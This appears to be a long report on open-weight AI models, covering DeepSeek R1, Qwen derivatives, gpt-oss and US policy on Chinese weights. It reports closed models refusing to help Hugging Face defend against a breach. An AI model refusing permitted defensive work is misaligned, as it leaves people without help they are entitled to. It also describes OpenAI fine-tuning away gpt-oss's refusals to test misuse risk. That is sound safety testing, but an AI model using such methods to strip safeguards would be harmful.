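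To find out whether a small model could get as far without a teacher, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base for more than 10,000 steps. It compared the result with its distilled model and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
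| Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation produced higher scores on every test and required much less computation, provided that someone else had already trained the teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone might never catch up with distilled ones. That was probably too pessimistic, since in March 2025 Alibaba reported 79.5 percent on the 2024 AIME for QwQ-32B, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning after some initial fine-tuning that it did not describe in detail.

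### What rivals reused

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification with almost no conditions, and said developers could train other models on R1's outputs. It had originally released V3's weights with a list of forbidden uses, but it released an updated version under the MIT licence in March 2025. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its training code.

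The projects that followed took different things from DeepSeek, although press reports often called all of them copies of R1:

| Project | Reused from DeepSeek | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Method | Qwen |
| Open-R1 | Method and outputs | Qwen |
| s1 | Nothing | Qwen |
| s1.1 | Outputs | Qwen |
| Kimi K2 | Architecture | Own pre-training |
| Mistral Large 3 | Architecture | Own pre-training |
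| R1 1776 | Weights | R1 |
| Cogito v2.1 | Weights | V3-Base |

Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, in a project called TinyZero that they reported cost less than $30. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. It had R1 solve a large set of mathematics problems, published about 220,000 of them with the solutions, and used them to train a small Qwen model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, as saying that DeepSeek had "basically showed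 its hand".

The method was less new to OpenAI, the leading developer. Mark Chen, a senior researcher there, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The paper mainly helped developers who did not yet have a reasoning model.

At the end of January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little fine-tuning data a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with worked solutions. When the model began to end its reasoning too early, their software added "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent. The solutions came from Google's Gemini, so s1 used neither R1's weights nor its outputs. The team later replaced them with solutions from R1 to make s1.1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

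*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) infers from the s1 result that the ability to reason is latent in pre-trained weights. The experiment supports this only in part, because the team started from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained. But a thousand examples could not have taught a model mathematics from scratch, so most of the ability must have been in the Qwen weights the team downloaded.

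**Architecture.** Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows V3's design, with the same compressed attention and small experts. Moonshot increased the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. It then pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of its own:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Moonshot used almost as much computation as DeepSeek had used for V3. It saved on design work but not on pre-training, as 01.AI had when it adopted Llama's architecture for Yi. In December 2025 the French company Mistral did much the same with Mistral Large 3, whose architecture is very similar to V3's except that it has fewer and larger experts.

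In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that sells an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, built the 671-billion-parameter Cogito v2.1 by post-training DeepSeek's base model. Neither company had pre-trained a model this large, and downloading DeepSeek's weights spared them a multimillion-dollar training run. Moonshot and Mistral had the money and staff for pre-training and preferred to train their own models.

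### The market shock of January 2025

On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could match OpenAI for less than $6 million, AI developers would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

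The cost figure was a month old by then, and it was for V3, not R1. Many commentators also compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, although it covered a single training run. V3's training still used only about an eleventh of the chip time of Llama 3.1 405B's. The saving over closed models was harder to judge because their developers didn't publish comparable figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but even by his account V3 was several times cheaper.

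The change in capability was real but smaller than the reaction suggested. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores about 133, R1 just under 140 and o1 142.8. In less than four weeks, the best open-weight model went from ten points behind the frontier to three. OpenAI's early o1 models had scored lower than R1, so the frontier did not reach R1's level until the full o1 came out in December, less than two months before R1. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking.

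*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put R1 12 points behind the closed frontier on a set of harder tests chosen for reasoning models, using a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. The paper also claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is an exaggeration, but R1 improved much less on software repair than on mathematics, and DeepSeek said that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

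Cloutier and colleagues note that investment in AI hardware soon recovered. The lead of frontier developers also recovered. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 147.3 on the index. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May, scored 142.2, about level with o1.

### From V3 to V4 Pro

DeepSeek kept building on V3's pre-training for the rest of 2025. V3.2, released on 1 December, scored 146.5, more than 13 points above the original V3. Epoch AI estimates its total training computation at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter more than V3's pre-training. Further training had therefore improved the same base model a lot with comparatively little computation, and anyone with the files could have attempted the same. But the frontier had also advanced, and V3.2 was seven points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released two weeks earlier and scored 153.5.

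In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, again with open weights. The model has about 1.6 trillion parameters and a newly pre-trained base. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since evaluated it.

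## 2024 to 2026: Qwen, Kimi and GLM become the models others train from

When DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models in January 2025, it used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for four of them. TinyZero, Open-R1 and s1 also started from Qwen. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, had been publishing Qwen models since August 2023. By early 2025, developers who wanted to train someone else's model further could usually find a Qwen model that fit their available chips.

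### Why developers started from Qwen

Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, with nothing between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and few teams had the hardware to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba filled the range in between. The two generations that most derivatives of this period used were Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which Alibaba described in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025):

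| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Training text | 18 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
| Languages and dialects | 29 | 119 |
| Ordinary models (billions of parameters) | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 |
| Open mixture-of-experts models | none | 30 billion (3 billion per token) and 235 billion (22 billion per token) |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, except for the 3B and 72B models | Apache 2.0 |

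Qwen2, released three months before Qwen2.5, was trained on 7 trillion tokens. Alibaba used its earlier models to produce or collect much of the additional text for later versions. For Qwen2.5, it had Qwen2 sort web pages by subject, then included fewer pages about shopping, social media and entertainment and more about science and technology. For Qwen3, it used one Qwen model to extract text from PDF documents and others to write textbooks, exercises and programs.

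Alibaba trained even the small models on nearly all of this text. For the smallest Qwen3, the standard estimate gives

6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³) = 1.3 × 10²³ operations

This is more than Meta used to train the original Llama 13B, a model over 20 times larger. A university group would be unlikely to use that much on such a small model, but it could download the result for free. In Alibaba's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was about as good as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched the old 72-billion-parameter flagship. A developer who switched to Qwen3 could therefore get similar results with about half the memory.

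Alibaba also published base models alongside the chat versions. A chat model already has a style and a set of refusals that a developer may have to train away, and an experiment like R1-Zero needs a model without them. For Qwen3, Alibaba published base versions of the models up to 14 billion parameters and of the smaller mixture-of-experts model, but not of the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models. It had offered the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen2.5 only through its cloud.

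Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, a looser licence than Meta's that let companies sell derivatives under any name. It restricted the 3-billion-parameter model to research and required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission for the 72-billion-parameter one. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Qwen had more derivatives than any other model by mid-2025.

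### Counting downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face hosts most open-weight models and records every download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the complete records from June 2020 to August 2025. Raw counts are misleading because much software downloads models automatically. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads a small version of Meta's OPT in its routine tests. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. To measure current popularity, they counted only downloads from each model's first year.

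For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent, which put China ahead for the first time. Larger shares went to unaffiliated individuals, with 33.8 percent, and international online groups, with 23.8 percent. Many of these accounts repackage other people's models. One that compresses models for use on personal computers had 16.4 percent of all downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen together. The ranking credits its copies of Qwen to that account, not to Alibaba.

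Hugging Face (2026) gave Chinese models a much higher share, 41 percent of the past year's downloads. The two figures may be closer than they look, because China's share in Longpre and colleagues' data is about 40 percent if individuals and online groups are left out. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models for *The ATOM Report*. They also found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and that the gap then widened.

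Qwen's lead is clearer in counts of derivatives. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, 4.7 times as many as Llama had. Google's models had 82,506. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, so about a quarter of the total appeared in the first seven months of 2026.

Alibaba's own numbers are larger. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads for all developers in five years, so Alibaba probably includes repeated downloads, downloads from other websites, or both. Its download figure therefore can't be compared with the 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta that Hugging Face reported for 2026.

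A derivative on Hugging Face can be anything from the result of months of training to a compressed copy that somebody made in an afternoon. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* ignores derivatives with five or fewer downloads to try to remove the trivial ones, and Qwen's share still grew throughout 2025. These counts also leave out private derivatives. Cursor never published Composer 2 and used Kimi K2.5 through another company's platform, so one of the most important commercial derivatives of a Chinese model hardly registers in any of them.

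### The claim that Chinese models reached 63 percent

Another widely repeated statistic comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reported that Chinese models' share of companies' token use there rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. It took the numbers from the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), which had taken them from a report by the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence. They appear to combine two different series, both about American companies:

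| Share | Period | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | First half of 2025 | CNBC, 7 July 2026 |
| 46 percent | Highest week up to mid-2026 | The same CNBC article |
| 63 percent | First week of July 2026 | GuruFocus and The Kobeissi Letter, two financial publishers |

Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* gives the CNBC figures. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credits the 63 percent figure to GuruFocus and adds that Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60 percent. The Kobeissi series starts at "less than 10%" in early 2025, not at 4.5 percent. Webull's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals as Token Share Among American Firms* calls 58 percent a record but gives 63 percent for one week in July, which makes sense only if the two numbers cover periods of different length. The share rose steeply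 in both series, but the starting figure of one should not be compared with the final figure of the other.

The rise is also specific to OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it. They reasoned that OpenRouter has a limited selection of models and a limited user base, and that it attracts people looking for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Dataconomy notes that free trials add to the token counts. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, nevertheless presented an earlier OpenRouter figure of nearly 30 percent as a share of global AI use.

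Adoption looks more modest in spending data. Ramp, which manages company expenses, found that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of its customers who bought AI paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune (2026). Buying tokens only shows that a customer runs a model, so evidence that developers trained further from Chinese weights has to come from individual products.

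### Products built on Chinese weights

The developers in the table below reported their own results, and none of the comparisons covers all abilities.

| Developer and model | Base | What it added | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Pre-training on code, reinforcement learning in its editor | 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 75.1 for GPT-5.4 |
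| Cognition, SWE-1.5 (October 2025) | Not named, probably GLM-4.6 | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | About 40 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, against 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ELYZA, ELYZA-Thinking-1.0 (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | Japanese pre-training, worked solutions | Close to OpenAI's o1-mini |
| Rakuten, Rakuten AI 3.0 (March 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | Training on Japanese | Ahead of GPT-4o on Japanese tests |
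| SK Telecom, A.X 4.0 (July 2025) | Qwen2.5-72B | Training on Korean | 78.3 percent on a Korean exam test, against 72.5 for GPT-4o |

Cursor's and Cognition's models came fairly close to the best closed models at coding, the one field in which the two companies sell products. Cognition, a San Francisco company that makes the coding agent Devin, said only that it had started from a leading open-source model. Outside developers concluded that this was GLM-4.6, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Both companies could use their own software as a training environment.

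The Japanese and Korean companies wanted a model that handled their own language well. They compared their results mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, so they were catching up with models eight months to almost two years old. That is still a big gain for a company with no large model of its own. A Japanese government programme for domestic AI covered part of Rakuten's costs. Rakuten's announcement did not mention DeepSeek, but users found the name in the model's configuration file.

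To avoid this kind of dependence, South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models from scratch. One of them, SK Telecom, trained a new 519-billion-parameter model for the competition instead of building on Qwen again. In January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver, whose entry contained an image-processing component that used weights from Qwen. The start-up Upstage, accused of copying a GLM model, showed its training records at a public meeting, and its accuser apologised.

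### Reinforcement learning that works only on Qwen

A developer that improves a downloaded model can easily misjudge how much of the improvement is its own work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with group relative policy optimisation, the method DeepSeek had used for R1, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

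| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| it agreed with the model's most common answer in 64 earlier tries | 27.1 |
| it agreed with an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put some answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. On OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, only correct rewards helped much. Llama models also gained little from the meaningless rewards or became worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than any of the models, the substitute rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

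Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen's tendency to work through problems by writing Python programs, although it had no means of running them. Before the training, about 65 percent of its answers contained such a program. These answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, and the others 28.0 percent. After training, even with random rewards, the share with programs rose above 90 percent.

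In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of the limit on how far one training step may change the model. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the software stops the update. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the software never stops it from rising. Over many random updates, the model therefore tends to do more of what it already does often.

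The habit does not explain the whole gain. If programs and other answers had stayed as accurate as before, an increase to 90 percent would have given

0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 = 57.6 percent

which is about 8 points above the starting score, not 21. Researchers still disagree about the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen had seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8 percent. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Alibaba itself acknowledged possible contamination in its report on Qwen2.5-Math.

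Other researchers think any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives this view some support. Its experiments rewarded models at random for responding to strings of meaningless tokens. For OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama, the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The instruction apparently brought out an ability that the models already had, and random updates sometimes reinforced it.

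Under any of these explanations, much of the improvement came from what was already in the weights that the researchers had downloaded. To check a 20-point gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen, a company needs to repeat the training with random rewards and test the result on problems written after Alibaba collected its training data. It can't search that data for the test problems, because Alibaba has not published it. The company should also try its method on another family of models before relying on it. Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen, and both often failed on Llama and OLMo. A company whose method depends on Qwen would find it hard to switch to another family if Alibaba stopped publishing weights.

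These experiments used short training runs on models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show that Cursor's much longer training of Kimi had similarly little effect.

### GLM-5, Kimi K3 and the problem of size

From mid-2025 the strongest Chinese open-weight models grew quickly. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, had 355 billion parameters. GLM-5, released in February 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, had 744 billion, of which it uses about 40 billion per token. Zhipu had reached GLM-5.3 by August. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April, then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July.

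K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, handles text and images, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*. Moonshot sold access immediately but scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July. It charged about $12 per million tokens, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. Cloutier and colleagues judged K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast. K3 scored higher on their set of benchmarks than Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

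A better open-weight model sets a lower cap on how far others can trail, but only for developers who can run and adapt it. At the 16 bytes per weight that ordinary fine-tuning requires, the memory alone comes to the following number of Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for fine-tuning | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.13 terabytes | 2 |
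| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.2 terabytes | 15 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 11.9 terabytes | 149 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 16.6 terabytes | 208 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 terabytes | 560 |

Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this, but the chips still have to hold the original model. K3 fills 35 H100s at one byte per parameter and 18 at half a byte, not counting memory for the text being processed. Fortune (2026) reported that even Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after the launch because demand had almost exhausted its computing capacity.

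Most downloads are of much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of users with a lot of hardware had pulled up the average. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) similarly found that models under 1 billion parameters received 83 percent of downloads over the site's whole history. Longpre and colleagues also found that published models were growing faster than downloaded ones, and suggested that users might take more than a year to catch up.

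A company without enough chips to run Kimi K3 can rent it, as with Llama 3.1 405B, and distil it into a smaller model where the licence allows. Alibaba still releases small models for such companies, even as its largest ones have grown. In 2026 it released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0, alongside a 2.4-trillion-parameter version with limits on commercial use. A single server of eight H100s has the roughly 430 gigabytes of memory needed to fine-tune every weight of the smaller Qwen model, but it cannot load Kimi K3 even at half a byte per parameter.

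## August 2025 to December 2026: gpt-oss and the American response to Chinese open weights

In the summer of 2025, as Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, the US government declared its support for open weights. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July, the White House argued that open models could become the standard in business and research around the world, and that the United States therefore had a strategic reason to supply them. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. The government's main tasks were to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

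Thirteen days later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

### Two reasoning models that fit on small machines

Both models are mixtures of experts that reason at length before answering. OpenAI published them under Apache 2.0, the same licence as most Qwen models.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
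| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128, of which the router picks 4 | 32, of which the router picks 4 |
| Size of the files | 65 gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |
| Hardware needed to run it | One 80-gigabyte chip | A machine with 16 gigabytes of memory |

The files are small because OpenAI quantised the experts' weights to an average of 4.25 bits each, including the shared scales. In the larger model the experts hold 114.7 billion weights, so they take up

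114.7 billion × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 61 gigabytes

and the remaining weights add about 4 gigabytes. Whereas llama.cpp compressed Llama after Meta had finished training it, OpenAI did the post-training with the weights already in this form, so the training could make up for some of the rounding.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for training the larger model. That is a quarter less than DeepSeek reported for V3, and would have cost $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The models were trained on "trillions of tokens" of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science and programming. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, and taught the models to search the web and run Python programs.

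### Testing for the worst misuse

OpenAI acknowledged that people could fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its refusals, so testing only the version it planned to publish would have missed part of the risk. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on specialised data, as an attacker might. They made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, neither of which refused requests, and measured how capable each had become.

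OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High", the level of capability at which the company's policy on severe risks calls for stronger safeguards. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

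The test was much more demanding than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. But it estimated what an attacker could do with the training methods of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. The comparison with existing models also becomes easier to pass as other developers publish more. Each release in a long series could add little to what was already available, even if the series as a whole greatly increased risk.

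### Below GPT-5 and probably below Qwen

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Alibaba had published an updated reasoning version of its largest Qwen3 model on 25 July. Epoch AI gives these scores, with the range of uncertainty around each:

| Model | Weights | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 146.9 | 143.7 to 153.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Open | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
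| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 145.6 | 142.4 to 152.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 141.0 | 137.1 to 147.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |

The best estimate for gpt-oss-120b is 9 points below GPT-5's and 5 points below Qwen's. The ranges of the two open models overlap between 142.3 and 148.0, so Qwen's advantage is likely but not certain. The gap to GPT-5 is more certain, though those ranges also overlap slightly. OpenAI had published a model about as good as GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the new closed family. The frontier had passed that level with o1 in December 2024, eight months earlier.

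OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described the larger model as nearly equal to o4-mini on core reasoning tests, but the model is 6 points below o4-mini on the index. Its uneven abilities may explain part of the difference. It solved 95.8 percent of the 2024 AIME and repaired 62.4 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, well above R1's 79.8 and 49.2 percent. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, it scored 44.4 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for R1.

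Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b and 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen. The gpt-oss figure may be too high, because reaching it in 2.1 million chip-hours would require each chip to average about 650 trillion operations per second, nearly twice the rate that DeepSeek and Meta achieved in their large runs.

### What a rival could take from gpt-oss

The release did not raise the best open-weight score, so it did not change the cap on lag that Alibaba had already set. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had little reason to start from a model that was probably weaker than the best Chinese one. The architecture also revealed little, since it combined techniques that other developers had already published.

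The reasoning text was more unusual, because OpenAI's API shows customers only a summary of its closed models' reasoning, while anyone running gpt-oss can read and save all of it. OpenAI had also avoided training the models to make this text look acceptable, so that researchers could use it to detect misbehaviour. Apache 2.0 allowed rivals to train their own models on this reasoning, which came from methods close to those behind o3. But R1 had allowed the same since January, under an equally permissive licence.

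OpenAI did not release the training data, the reinforcement-learning environments or the base models. Without a base model, nobody could repeat an experiment like R1-Zero on gpt-oss or redo its post-training differently from the start. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company had withheld its most valuable intellectual property.

Companies that could not or would not use Chinese models gained the most from gpt-oss-120b. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's last large open release, scored 133.1, nearly 8 points less. gpt-oss-120b was also much cheaper to run than Qwen3-235B, which uses more than four times as many parameters for each token. It runs on one H100, but ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights takes 16 bytes per weight, or 1.9 terabytes of memory, which requires 24 H100s.

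### The White House threatens Chinese models

American policy on Chinese weights was fairly relaxed until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, according to @IT, the White House had stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models. It suggested that it might impose sanctions or forbid American companies to use Chinese models.

A ban would do more harm to companies that had trained their own models from Chinese weights than to those that only ran them. A customer who rents Kimi can switch to another model with some rewriting and testing. Cursor would have to replace the Kimi base of Composer 2 and repeat its own training, which Cursor says took most of the computation used to make the model.

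Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page open letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". The letter did not directly mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, but Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that reports of a revived push for a ban had appeared only four days earlier.

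| When they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and 18 others |
| The following weekend | Google and OpenAI, among others |
| By 2 August | 235 in all, including Amazon |
| Had not signed by 27 July | Anthropic |

The Next Web, in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and other outlets noted that Google and OpenAI had not signed. Both companies then signed. Neither had to change its practices to do so, since each published smaller models and kept its best ones closed. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), reported that Anthropic had still not signed after the weekend.

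### The case for open weights and Anthropic's objection

The signatories began with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems, although many people in the 1980s thought software would advance only if companies controlled their code tightly. They expected open models to become a similar common foundation. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, from Fox Business, quotes their argument that American leadership would depend on how widely AI spread through the economy rather than on a single frontier model.

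They also disputed that closed models are safer, writing that these models are not inherently safe because people can break into them or misuse them (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They accepted that unlawful copying from closed models through distillation was a legitimate concern, but wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies instead of broad limits on a useful technique.

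One incident supports their point about security. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, its staff asked closed frontier models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, because defending a system can look much like attacking one. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM instead, according to @IT. A company with access only to closed models would have had to wait for a developer to make an exception.

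Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards and that people could use them to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology. Like Shevlane's case for structured access, the objection rests on the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights, a point OpenAI had accepted when it published gpt-oss. The comparison with open-source software is weakest here, because nobody can yet read a model's weights to find and repair flaws, as programmers can with source code. The danger also grows with capability, so OpenAI's reassuring test of gpt-oss is little evidence that a model as strong as K3 is safe.

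Critics reply that making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill that a model does not supply. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because the work is done on a computer and capable models could make malicious software very cheap to produce.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while the developers of closed models would gain customers if the government restricted open ones. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta had launched the closed Muse Spark in April.

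Much of the disagreement comes from treating restrictions on releasing models and restrictions on using them as one policy. Anthropic's concern about misuse is a strong reason to test a powerful model before anyone publishes it, and perhaps to keep some models closed. But it does little to justify forbidding American companies to use weights that are already public, because a criminal can download the same files even if the law forbids it. Such a ban would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws in the models, dependence on Chinese suppliers, or punishment for distillation.

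### Congress considers support instead of a ban

In August Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the administration for incentives for American companies to publish more weights. He also wanted to make it harder for Chinese developers of open models to use American chips, GigaLaw reports in *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*.

On 27 August Representative Gabe Evans, another Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. Evans's office describes its main provisions in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026):

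- The Commerce Department would look for barriers that keep people from adopting American open models, and work with companies to remove them.
- It would assess models from foreign adversaries for risks to data, security and supply chains, and for censorship and weak safeguards.
- It would publish the results, with a comparison of how foreign and American models perform, what they cost and how many people use them.

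These provisions largely continue the 2025 Action Plan and do not include a ban. The bill requires an American model to come from US developers and excludes models developed by covered nations or entities they control. The office's description does not make clear how this would apply to a derivative such as R1 1776, which an American company made from Chinese weights.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Eleven other AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November, so different members will choose which bills to take up next year.

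Chip controls made more progress that autumn. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties were also trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Such measures could reduce the supply of Chinese open weights without regulating them directly, because a developer with less computing power has weaker models to publish.

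### From Nemotron to Ergo

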